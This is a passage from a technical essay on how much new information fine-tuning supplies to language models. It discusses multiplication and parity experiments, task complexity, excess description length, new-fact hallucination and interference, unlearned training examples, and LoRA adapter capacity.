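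The successful model stored intermediate results in its internal state as it processed the problem. In the first layer, attention heads selected pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions in the text. When the model generated a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer retrieved the products it needed from those positions.

To check that this was what the failed model lacked, the team trained the two-layer model on answers only, but added a second loss that rewarded two attention heads for containing the correct total t_k at each digit. The model then solved 99% of problems without having seen written steps. It had the same architecture as the failed model, so that architecture was capable of multiplication, although the University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?* describes the failed model as lacking an architecture that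 can store and retrieve intermediate results.

These results are a problem for the selection view. Bai and colleagues' successful model learned the multiplication procedure without any pre-training, from the same kind of training that Deng and colleagues gave GPT-2. That makes it harder to argue that GPT-2 had already picked up multiplication in pre-training and that Deng and colleagues only brought it out.

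The argument that fine-tuning only builds on existing abilities is stronger for larger models. With five worked examples in its prompt, GPT-4 (2023) solved 77% of four-digit multiplication problems when it wrote out the steps and 4% when it didn't. It could clearly carry out the procedure already, so training it to skip the steps would mostly speed up an existing ability. But the examples didn't get it to do the calculation internally, and it solved no five-digit problems without writing out the steps.

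### Other ways to supply the steps

Models can also learn long multiplication without written steps. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a model of GPT-2 Small's size from scratch on 300,000 problems with numbers of one to five digits, showing only the answers and no working. In the ordinary format, the model got 8% of four-digit problems right. Adding zeros to make all the numbers the same length raised this to 73%, writing the answers backwards instead raised it to 28%, and doing both raised it to 100%. A model trained with both changes on numbers of up to fifteen digits was almost perfect up to twelve.

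This seems to contradict the result from Bai and colleagues, whose numbers were also equal in length and written backwards. Shen and colleagues used more examples and made many more passes over them, which may explain part of the difference. But they also mixed short numbers with long ones. In their layout, 00007 × 00006 is a five-digit problem with only one nonzero product, and 00047 × 00006 adds a carry. Such problems may teach the parts of the procedure separately, much as written steps do.

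In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) combined written steps with separate practice on each part of the calculation. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B on single-digit multiplication, small additions, picking out a digit and joining digits together. They then trained it on 1,800 worked examples of multiplying a four- to six-digit number by a single digit. The model got 42.1% of new problems right, compared with 13.5% for a copy trained on the full multiplication problems without the separate practice. After that practice, the model was at least 99% accurate on each part, but a long calculation has many steps at which an error can occur.

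### A small rule can be hard to find

The rule for multiplication is much smaller than the ICD table. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) trained a network with 321 parameters to multiply binary numbers. At 32 bits per parameter, that is about 10,000 bits, less than a hundredth of the upper estimate for the table.

Wei's network had a lot of help, though. Its input grid already contained every product of two digits, so it only had to learn to move these to the right place, add them and carry. It repeatedly updates each cell from its immediate neighbours until the grid stops changing. Wei also trained it on single steps of the calculation rather than on final answers. The 321 parameters therefore don't include everything needed to multiply, but they show that the part the network had to learn is tiny.

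A rule can take even fewer bits and still be nearly impossible to learn from answers. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give the example of parity. The input is a string of 25 zeros and ones, and the answer depends on whether a hidden set of 12 positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Specifying those 12 positions takes only about 22 bits. But a learner that has found 11 of them still does no better than chance, because the last one can always flip the answer. Gradient descent improves a model through small changes that each reduce the loss, and a partly right solution to parity doesn't reduce it.

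A small network failed to learn this rule from the training answers when a tenth of them were deliberately wrong. It succeeded when the researchers also gave it the parity of the first hidden position, the first two, the first three and so on, and then gradually removed these hints. Mixing examples with different numbers of hints also worked, so the hints don't have to be removed gradually.

Multiplication poses a milder form of the same difficulty, because a model can get the outer digits right before it has learned the middle ones. This difficulty explains why tables and rules need different data. For a table of medical codes, the model only has to learn the answers, but each example supplies an entry that the others don't, so the training data has to cover every code, preferably in several wordings. A few examples may in principle be enough to identify a rule such as long multiplication,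 but a model can remain stuck even after training on hundreds of thousands of answers. It needs help with the intermediate results, even though anyone who knows the rule could calculate them from the problem.

### Beyond the training range

A model that has memorised a table of codes can't work out entries that weren't in it. Related diseases have similar codes, so the model might guess the category of a missing entry, but not the exact code. It can handle new wordings of codes it has learned, as the Mainz diagnoses show. Germany updates its version of ICD-10 every year, so a model that relies on memory would need further training to keep up.

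A rule should work on numbers of any length. Wei's network, trained on numbers of two to six binary digits, made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Wei gave the same grid to several larger networks, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They learned each step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat the steps on numbers longer than those in training.

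Language models trained to multiply can usually handle numbers only slightly longer than those in their training data. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on numbers of four, five or six digits. The model could also multiply numbers of up to nine digits, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond that. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports better results on longer numbers when the model writes out every step and one of the two numbers stays short. Deng and colleagues trained and tested on numbers of the same length, so their 99% accuracy on nine-digit problems doesn't show that the model could multiply numbers of other lengths.

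There is some evidence that removing the written steps makes a model's knowledge narrower. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers to sum as many as 25 numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a given number. Models that wrote down every intermediate result also succeeded on sequences from a different distribution than the training data. After the researchers removed the steps, many models still did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of sequences but much worse on the others. In two runs that the researchers followed closely, accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences fell further as they removed more steps.

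The models probably weren't performing the same steps internally. Some succeeded with a single layer, which can't perform 25 steps in sequence, and making a model wider helped more than making it deeper. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the models found shortcuts that combine many inputs at once and work less reliably on unfamiliar data. They also prove that a simplified transformer can learn parity with hints and still be right on every possible input once the hints are removed. But in the proof, they fix in advance the part of the network that decides whether a total is odd or even. Real models have to learn that part too, which the researchers think is the main reason those models did worse on unfamiliar sequences.

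## How much information the training has to supply

Measuring the information that training supplies in bits lets researchers compare tasks as different as medical coding and long multiplication, and makes the claim that fine-tuning adds little to a model more precise. Researchers have proposed two measures. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that makes a model good at a task. Excess description length (EDL) is the amount of useful information that a particular training run put into the model.

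### The shortest program for a task

Suppose a programmer has a model's weights, θ, and wants to score at least d on a task T. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program P that achieves this with the help of the weights:

C(T_d | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ d }

The score is an average over all the task's possible inputs, so a program can't pass by storing the answers to a few known questions. A program for school mathematics problems would be very long without a model, because it would have to interpret English, but might need only a few lines with a good one. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that pre-training lets short programs score highly on many complex tasks.

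No method can find the shortest program for every task, so the team wrote three kinds of program and measured them. Each program that reaches the score sets an upper limit on the complexity:

- A prompt program stores instructions or examples and puts them before each question.
- A data program stores training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions.
- An adapter program stores the numbers in a trained adapter, usually at 16 bits each.

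Measured this way, the three usual arguments for the selection view are all claims about the length of a program.

The programs use the model itself to compress the text they store. A piece of text with probability p under the model takes about −log₂ p bits, so a word with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and a word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Ordinary English takes up very little space, while text in an unknown language takes much more. The Python script that runs everything also counts toward the total, but standard software libraries don't.

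### Half a kilobyte for better French

The team tested three open models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters and two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. They scored translation from English into French with BLEU, which measures the overlap of words and phrases with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 before adaptation, and a program of 3,992 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised this to 34.43. On school mathematics, none of the three models scored above 29.6% without help, but a program of 4,358 bits brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%.

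Most of those bits probably encode the script. A script that puts examples in the prompt takes 3,704 bits. If these two programs work this way, as most of the shortest ones did, the compressed examples take only 288 bits for French and 654 for mathematics. A script that runs the unadapted model takes 2,952 bits, so improving the model's French took about 1,000 more. That is too few to hold a French dictionary, so the model must have known French already.

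Higher scores required far more information. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% in mathematics with a program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a small photograph. The pre-trained Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits for its best mathematics score and 25 million for its best instruction-following score. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at 50 billion bits, roughly what it takes to store every weight in the model. The best short programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones used training examples, and the best long ones used adapters.

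Pre-training accounts for most of what these programs achieve. No program got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% in mathematics when its weights were random, compared with 67.6% when they were pre-trained. In models that developers had already post-trained, lengthening programs beyond 10,000 bits hardly improved the scores. The team concludes that post-training mainly lets much shorter programs achieve strong performance.

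That conclusion needs some caution. The team points out that the post-training data included material from the mathematics and instruction tests' training sets. SmolLM3's best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so its later training did more than shorten the program. But this gain can't all be attributed to SFT, because the developers also trained the model on another 3.2 trillion tokens of text between pre-training and post-training.

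In the earlier experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only a model's last layer and treated whatever that couldn't recover as more than superficial. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training the last layer gives long, inaccurate programs. If it fails on a task, that doesn't show the task needs much new information, because a short prompt may do better.

But pre-training data contains plenty of material on school mathematics, French and following instructions, so the selection view is most likely to hold for these tasks. Results on them don't show how long a program for Klingon or ndonnx would have to be.

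### Counting bits as a model learns

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues, measures the information a model takes in during training. The paper explains the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers.

Alice compresses the first answer with the model and sends it to Bob. They both train their copies of the model on that answer, and she uses the updated model to compress the next one. As the model improves, the answers become more predictable and her messages get shorter. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him its weights.

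Part of what Alice sent teaches the model something about future answers. The rest is detail that stays unpredictable. EDL separates the two:

EDL = Σ ℓ_i − n × L_test

Here ℓ_i is the loss in bits on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on a held-out test. Suppose the losses on four examples are 8, 6, 3 and 2 bits, a total of 19. If the finished model's average test loss is 1 bit, four examples at that loss would total 4 bits, so the EDL is 19 − 4 = 15 bits.

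The subtraction keeps memorised noise out of the total. If coin tosses decide the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the answers take about 1,000 bits to encode. The model may memorise every one, but 1,000 new coin tosses would still take at least 1,000 bits to encode, so the EDL is about zero.

For the medical codes, the EDL would depend heavily on the test. If the questions covered the same codes in new words, and the model did well, the EDL could be around a million bits. If they covered only codes missing from the training data, the EDL would be close to zero, because knowing one code is little help in predicting another. EDL also gives little weight to rare cases. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of questions adds only about 0.01 bits per example, even if it matters a great deal to the patients affected.

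A single example can supply many bits. Suppose 1,024 rules are equally plausible and all but one predict "yes" for a certain question. If the answer is "no", only one rule is left, and the example has supplied 10 bits. Such answers are rare, and on average a yes-or-no answer can supply at most 1 bit about the rule, although one passage in the paper implies otherwise. Longer answers can supply more, and a model that already has several relevant skills may need only a few bits to determine which one to use.

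EDL describes a training run, not a dataset. The small network that couldn't learn parity from noisy answers would have a low EDL, even though those answers contained enough information to identify the rule. EDL also depends on the coding method. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) found that a very similar measure typically gave figures several times larger than a more efficient code did. An EDL of 20,000 bits therefore doesn't show that the model needed that much information.

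### Telling a format from a skill

An invented example shows how EDL can tell a model that lacks a skill from one that has it but answers in the wrong format. Suppose each answer costs both models 10 bits at first, and both learn the format after 10 examples. From then on, the model with the latent skill predicts every answer perfectly. The other still pays 8 bits per answer until it learns the skill after 500 examples, and nothing after that. This table shows their EDL in bits for training sets of different sizes:

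| Examples | Latent skill, total | Latent skill, per example | Missing skill, total | Missing skill, per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 5.00 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 4,020 | 4.02 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 4,020 | 0.40 |

When the skill is latent, the EDL per example only falls as the training set grows, because the first few examples supply everything useful. When the skill is missing, the EDL per example falls as the format becomes familiar, rises sharply once the training set is large enough to teach the skill, and then falls again. Donoway and colleagues take the rise as the sign that training is teaching the skill. They also recommend counting the loss only on the part of the output containing the answer, which removes most of the early effect of format. For a tool call, that would mean leaving out the brackets and special markers.

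Real learning is less abrupt, but a rise is also likely when a task has many separate parts, because a small training set covers only some of them while the test covers them all. A program that picked ndonnx functions at random, one at a time, would need about 1,030 picks on average to include all 179 at least once. Jeong and colleagues' learning curves for made-up vocabularies are flat at first and then steep, which resembles teaching in this respect, but they measured translation scores, so we don't know how the EDL behaved.

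A companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports experiments on several model families, with tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance.

In the most persuasive experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in the usual notation. They report that a task that had shown the pattern of teaching then showed the pattern of elicitation, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Earlier learning shouldn't have made so much difference if EDL only reflected how hard a task is. When they shuffled the answers at random, the EDL fell almost to zero, as it should.

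The number of parameters that training has to change is another clue to how much information it supplies. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits. That may be enough to bring out an existing skill, but it is too little to store a new vocabulary.

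### The cost of 2,000 words

We can estimate how much information a new vocabulary contains. Suppose a model already knows 2,000 meanings and has a list of 2,000 invented words, but doesn't know which word has which meaning. The first word could have any of the 2,000 meanings, the second any of the remaining 1,999, and so on, which makes 2,000! possible dictionaries. Picking out the right one takes

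log₂(2000!) ≈ 19,000 bits

or about 2.4 kilobytes. This is a rough estimate of what the vocabulary contains, not a measurement of a model. It comes to about 9.5 bits per word.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, applied the same calculation to the 40,000 words and idioms that they assume an adult English speaker knows. They got about 554,000 bits, which they treat as a lower limit on how much people learn about word meanings.

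The 19,000-bit estimate for 2,000 words leaves out their spelling, which a model also has to learn. Mollica and Piantadosi calculated that an average English word takes 43 bits to specify if we know only how common each sound is, and 16 if we also know which sounds tend to follow one another. If the invented words are similar to English ones, writing out all 2,000 next to their meanings would take between 32,000 and 86,000 bits. This already includes matching the words to their meanings, so we shouldn't add the 19,000 bits.

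Grammar may add little information. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for English syntax is about 700 bits, and their upper estimate is about 1,400. These figures are very rough, but they fit the finding that Kalamang vocabulary helped translation much more than explanations of grammar did.

Their figures also help assess the reply that a model learning Klingon only gets new labels for old concepts. Their best guess is that a word's meaning contains 300 bits of information, about 30 times the 9.5 bits needed to match a known meaning to a word. If that is roughly right, the defender is correct that pre-training supplied most of what the model needs to use the word. But the 9.5 bits per word are still new, and the model can't translate without them.

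The vocabulary is small compared with what a model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the vocabulary's 19,000 bits would need about 9,500 parameters. A rank-16 adapter with tens of millions of parameters could hold more than a thousand such vocabularies, if adapters store facts as efficiently as the models in that study.

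### The cases on one scale

This table gives rough sizes for what training, or a prompt, has to add in several of the cases so far:

| What the model needs | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| A stretch factor for longer inputs | 16 |
| A hidden parity rule (12 of 25 positions) | 22 |
| A one-line format for tool calls | 300 |
| Better French from Olmo3-7B, beyond the basic script | 1,000 |
| The learned part of Wei's binary multiplication | 10,000 |
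| 2,000 invented words matched to known meanings | 19,000 |
| 47,000 new tokens matched to tools | 660,000 |
| The ICD-10 table | 1,200,000 |

Only the French figure comes from a measured program. The others are estimates of what the model has to learn, and the multiplication figure assumes Wei's specially designed network. A script for using the invented vocabulary would add a few thousand bits, so the whole vocabulary program would be five or six times as long as the French one.

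All of these are tiny compared with pre-training. Olmo3-7B's first training stage used nearly 24 terabytes of text, about ten billion times as much as the 2,000 words. This ratio overstates the difference, because a model doesn't store most of what it reads in its weights. But even at 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 14 billion bits, more than 700,000 times the vocabulary estimate.

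As we saw with the parity rule, we can't judge how hard information is to learn from its size. We also can't judge whether it is new. A random 20-character password contains about 130 bits, far fewer than the French program needed, but no amount of pre-training would let a model work it out.

The largest entry in the table also shows that we can't distinguish teaching from eliciting by a program's length alone. That entry consists of mostly arbitrary codes and takes 1.2 million bits. The program that brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% in mathematics is about as big, but it mainly helps the model with a familiar kind of problem.

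### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues object that if fine-tuning only brings out existing abilities, a few examples should be enough to reach a model's best score. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores kept rising with the number of examples D, roughly following a power law:

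score ∝ D^(1/b)

where b depends on the model and task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. A score can't exceed 100%, so this can only hold over a limited range. The team used at most 15,000 examples.

They attribute the gains to better reasoning because total mistakes closely followed reasoning errors as training increased (r² was 0.98 in mathematics for Llama-3 8B, where 1 is a perfect fit). But total mistakes followed formatting errors almost as closely (r² was 0.93), so the correlations are weaker evidence than the earlier finding that formatting errors levelled off much sooner.

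Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis should apply to a chosen score rather than the best possible one. A short program can take a model to 72% in mathematics even if the next few points need hundreds of times as many bits. This answers the objection but weakens the hypothesis, because its defenders can always choose a lower score that a shorter program can reach.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from Interconnects, argues instead that most of the gains come early even in very large fine-tuning runs, such as one with up to 14.3 million mathematics instructions. But many learning curves have this shape, including ones where a model learns something new. On a power law with b greater than 1, each extra example always adds less than the one before. Early gains therefore don't show that the ability was already there.

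Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with 100 news events shows how much earlier fine-tuning can matter. They first trained Llama-3 8B to answer questions in several steps, using material from before the events. After further training on the events, it scored 55% on two-step questions, compared with 37% for a base model trained only on the events. With each event in the prompt, the scores were 71% and 34%. Both models had the same information about the events, but the earlier fine-tuning had made the first better at using it. This fits the definition of task complexity, which depends on the weights a program starts with, and therefore on any earlier fine-tuning.

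### Why no length counts as superficial

To test the hypothesis, we would have to decide how short a program must be, and how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose these thresholds, so they report the whole range of lengths and scores.

The choice of threshold would decide most of the disputed cases. If "superficial" means less than a megabyte, everything in the table qualifies, even the full set of medical codes. If it means less than a kilobyte, the French program qualifies but the 2,000 invented words don't. Nothing about the models changes between a kilobyte and a megabyte that would justify choosing one threshold over the other.

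Another problem with using length to defend the selection view is that the restated hypothesis can be true even when SFT teaches the model something new. A program that translated Klingon without a language model would have to include a great deal about English, while one that used a model might need only a few kilobytes of vocabulary and grammar. Klingon could therefore support the hypothesis, since pre-training makes the program so much shorter. But the model still lacks that vocabulary and grammar until training or a prompt supplies them.

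### What the base model can reach

In May 2026, Li and Liu proposed a test based on what a base model can reach in practice, which doesn't depend on the length of a program. They divide the behaviours within a model's reach into a "basin" of those that appear reliably in ordinary use and a "tail" of those that appear only after many attempts. SFT that strengthens behaviours in either group is elicitation.

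If the base model gives the right answer with probability p₀, specifying that answer takes −log₂ p₀ bits, and producing it by sampling takes about 1/p₀ attempts. A 10-bit answer takes about 1,000 attempts, a 20-bit answer about a million, and a 30-bit answer about a billion. So repeated sampling can make up for only a few tens of missing bits per answer. A five-word Klingon sentence takes 52 bits to specify if each word is equally likely to be any of the 1,427 on the list.

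This limit applies to whole answers. For example, the earlier twenty-step procedure is 20 bits away as a whole but only 1 bit away at each step. If a program can check every step, the model needs about 40 attempts at single steps instead of about a million at the whole procedure.

The same argument would not work for Klingon, even though identifying each word takes only about 10.5 bits. A model guessing from the list would find the word within 1,427 attempts if someone told it when it was right, but most of the information would then come from the person checking the guesses. Li and Liu count bringing in new information as a way of extending a model's reach, so this would be teaching.

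Lucky guesses also make pass@k an imperfect measure of reach. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) uses it as one practical measure of which complete solutions a base model can produce, but doesn't equate the two. Li and Liu likewise say that their concept has no single correct estimate. The result depends on the base model, how people sample from it, how they score the answers and how much computing they have available.

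So this proposal needs a cut-off too, but people can choose one for practical reasons. A company that checks one answer per customer request may reasonably treat an ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts as missing. A safety tester has to count that ability as present if someone who wants to misuse the model could make 10,000 attempts and recognise the one that works.

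## When fine-tuning on new material fails

A training set can contain everything a model needs for a new ability and still fail to teach it. The model may learn nothing, or it may memorise the examples and be unable to use them anywhere else. It may also learn the material well but lose something it could do before. Each of these failures can produce a low score, but their remedies differ. Much of the research concerns simple facts, because it is fairly easy to check whether a model knew a fact before training.

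### Facts the model didn't know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, made the first careful measurement of what new facts do to a model. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions drawn from the database Wikidata. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in all. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

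| Group | Most probable answer | Random samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

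The team made training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts, and fine-tuned the model for 50 passes over each set. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to answer them from its pre-training. If the test score fell, the model had started giving false answers to questions it could answer before, which the team counts as a form of hallucination.

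The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test score peaked after five to ten passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned every example, and the test score had fallen. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown examples it has learned. Learning unknown facts that make up half of the training set therefore lowers the score by about 4 points.

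Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. Overall accuracy fell from a peak of 37.5% to 25.8% after 50 passes, and accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The harm also spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training data, but it was smaller there, with a coefficient for U of −3.0 instead of −8.3. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for.

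Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early, removing the unknown facts, or replacing the answers to them with "I don't know". In a training set where half the facts were unknown, a model trained with the replaced answers answered only 55.6% of the questions after 50 passes, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8%. With the original answers, the model answered every question and its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

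Gekhman and colleagues take the slow learning as support for the view that models get most of their facts from pre-training, but the model did eventually learn every unknown fact in its training set. They also found that SFT affects more than style. Training on "maybe known" facts gave a higher test score than training on highly known ones (43.6% against 40.5%), because the model got better at recalling facts it had previously recalled only some of the time. A defender of the selection view can reasonably count that improvement as elicitation.

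### Why new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on known facts left out of training. Its accuracy reached 93% as it learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, it finished at 96%, so the unknown facts caused the drop.

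The team considered three explanations: the model was running out of storage, it was learning to guess, or the new facts were interfering with similar old ones. To test these, the team invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by 4 points at most.

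Interference explains that difference. Neither a shortage of storage nor a habit of guessing explains it, since the codes came with just as many new answers. With 10,000 places, the team also tried names that were part realistic and part code. The loss was 10.3 points for fully realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the mixtures, and 2.1 for pure codes.

A simplified model of memory shows why similar names interfere. Suppose the network represents each subject by a vector k and each possible answer by a vector u. When it learns a new fact, the score of answer y for an old subject changes by

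η × [u_y · (u_new − ū)] × [k_new · k_old]

where η is the learning rate, u_new the vector of the new answer and ū the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece too, because the network represents both as cities. A random code has less in common with Milan, so the push is weaker.

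Guessing may still play a part. The experiment with invented places used only one kind of question, while Gekhman and colleagues saw harm spread to other kinds. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Most of this damage can be avoided. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then trained it on everything, penalizing it when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This reduced the drop on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new ones. On 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the same method reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. LoRA didn't help nearly as much at any rank they tried.

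Another of their experiments nearly separates selecting from teaching. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and kept its old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones, which is close to what the selection view describes. With ordinary SFT, which changes all the layers, it learned 95% of the new facts.

### Do paraphrases cure the problem?

These experiments presented each fact in a single wording, which is a poor way to teach it. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on facts about companies and found that accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases per fact, levelling off at about three.

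*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that repeating the same text helped for about 20 exposures, after which performance fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, models kept improving until about 40 exposures. But paraphrasing helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters, and it slightly harmed a model with 1 billion. Larger training batches, which mixed in more general text, also prevented much of the drop, so paraphrases then added little on questions that required inference. Larger batches helped much less with learning the facts themselves.

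Model size seems to matter in other ways too. In *New News* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned new facts poorly even when the researchers used as much computation on them as on a model with 14 billion. Learning new facts well apparently requires something that larger models already have, perhaps better representations of related facts.

It is less clear that paraphrases protect old knowledge. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) argues that paraphrases and extra known facts make training less disruptive because they help the model connect a new fact to its existing knowledge. But if similarity between names causes the damage, rewording a sentence about Bergadena shouldn't prevent it, since the name still resembles those of real cities.

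### Training examples that models never learn

SFT can also fail to teach a model some of its own training examples. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in two sizes of Qwen, two sizes of Llama 2, and OLMo 2 7B. After the training loss had stopped falling, they turned each training example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer as the correct option. They asked each question several times and counted the example as unlearned if the model was right less than 20% of the time. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples were unlearned.

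This figure is rough. With four options and five attempts, a model guessing at random would be right at least once 76% of the time, so the test would miss most of the examples the model was guessing at. On the other hand, a model that had learned to write an answer might do badly in an unfamiliar multiple-choice format.

The team then looked for causes. In this table, the examples of conflict and forgetting come from their study, the inconsistent data comes from Kovalenko and Redchych's tool-call experiment, and the other two are illustrations:

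| Cause | Share of unlearned examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks knowledge it needs | 18.7% | A question about a drug's side effects, when the model has never met the drug |
| The data conflicts with what the base model learned | 13.2% | The data names Joe Biden as US president, but the model learned that it was Donald Trump |
| The training data is inconsistent | 14.1% | Some answers call an available tool and others deny having it |
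| Later training overwrites earlier training | 17.4% | The model gets worse at the summaries it trained on first |
| Rare or complex patterns get too little training | 14.6% | A few sarcastic reviews among thousands of sincere ones |

The shares add up to only 78%, and the paper doesn't account for the rest.

Xue and colleagues tested each cause by trying to fix it. To supply missing knowledge, they collected about 20 documents on each unfamiliar subject, continued pre-training on a mixture of these documents and general text, and repeated the SFT. On a set of medical questions, the share of material the model learned rose from 65.3% to 82.1%. Increasing SFT from two passes to ten raised the share only to 66.8%.

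They conclude that SFT alone can't fill such gaps. However, ten passes may have been too few. Gekhman and colleagues' model had learned only a small part of its unknown facts by then, but all of them by the fiftieth. The continued pre-training also gave the model new documents, so its advantage may come more from the added material than from the type of training.

The other fixes had smaller effects. Where new material conflicted with earlier knowledge, more pre-training on those subjects raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points. Removing wrong examples and putting contradictory ones in separate batches raised Qwen 7B's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.1%. Choosing the number of passes for each dataset, so that difficult patterns got more training, raised it from 88.2% to 90.1% on another set of tasks.

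Forgetting during training was easier to see. The model scored 0.41 on the first tenth of its training data and 0.61 on the last tenth, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with a reference summary. Shuffling the data and repeating examples from any dataset whose score had dropped raised the first score to 0.53 and left the second nearly unchanged at 0.60.

More training doesn't always help, as with the models that failed to learn multiplication from answers alone. The missing prerequisite can also be something other than a fact, as with N'Ko, where it was partly a set of usable tokens.

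Supplying the missing knowledge can also weaken a model's general performance. When Xue and colleagues continued OLMo 2's pre-training in this way, its scores fell by 1.2% to 8.1% on all six general benchmarks they report. They suggest that the model was still adjusting to the new information. Ordinary forgetting would explain the drop just as well, and they did not test whether more training would reverse it.

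### How much an adapter can hold

Fine-tuning may also fail because it changes too few weights to hold the new material. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compared LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized instruction datasets, LoRA learned just as fast and reached the same loss when the settings were suitable. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

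The researchers estimate how large an adapter has to be from the size of the data and Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter. The text in a typical training set takes about 1 bit per token to encode, judging by the total loss during the first pass (the same total from which EDL starts). An adapter would therefore need about one parameter for every two tokens to memorise a whole dataset. This is an upper estimate, since a model can learn a task without memorising its examples.

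A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and can store roughly 80 million bits. LIMA's entire training set would take up about 1% of that, and the table of medical codes about 1.5%. The Basque corpus would need more than 40 times the adapter's capacity.

LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning in three situations:

- The dataset is too large for the adapter. Learning then slows down instead of stopping at a fixed limit. This may explain why *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which included training on about 20 billion tokens, found a disadvantage for LoRA.
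- The adapter changes only the attention layers. An adapter on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, did better with about the same number of parameters.
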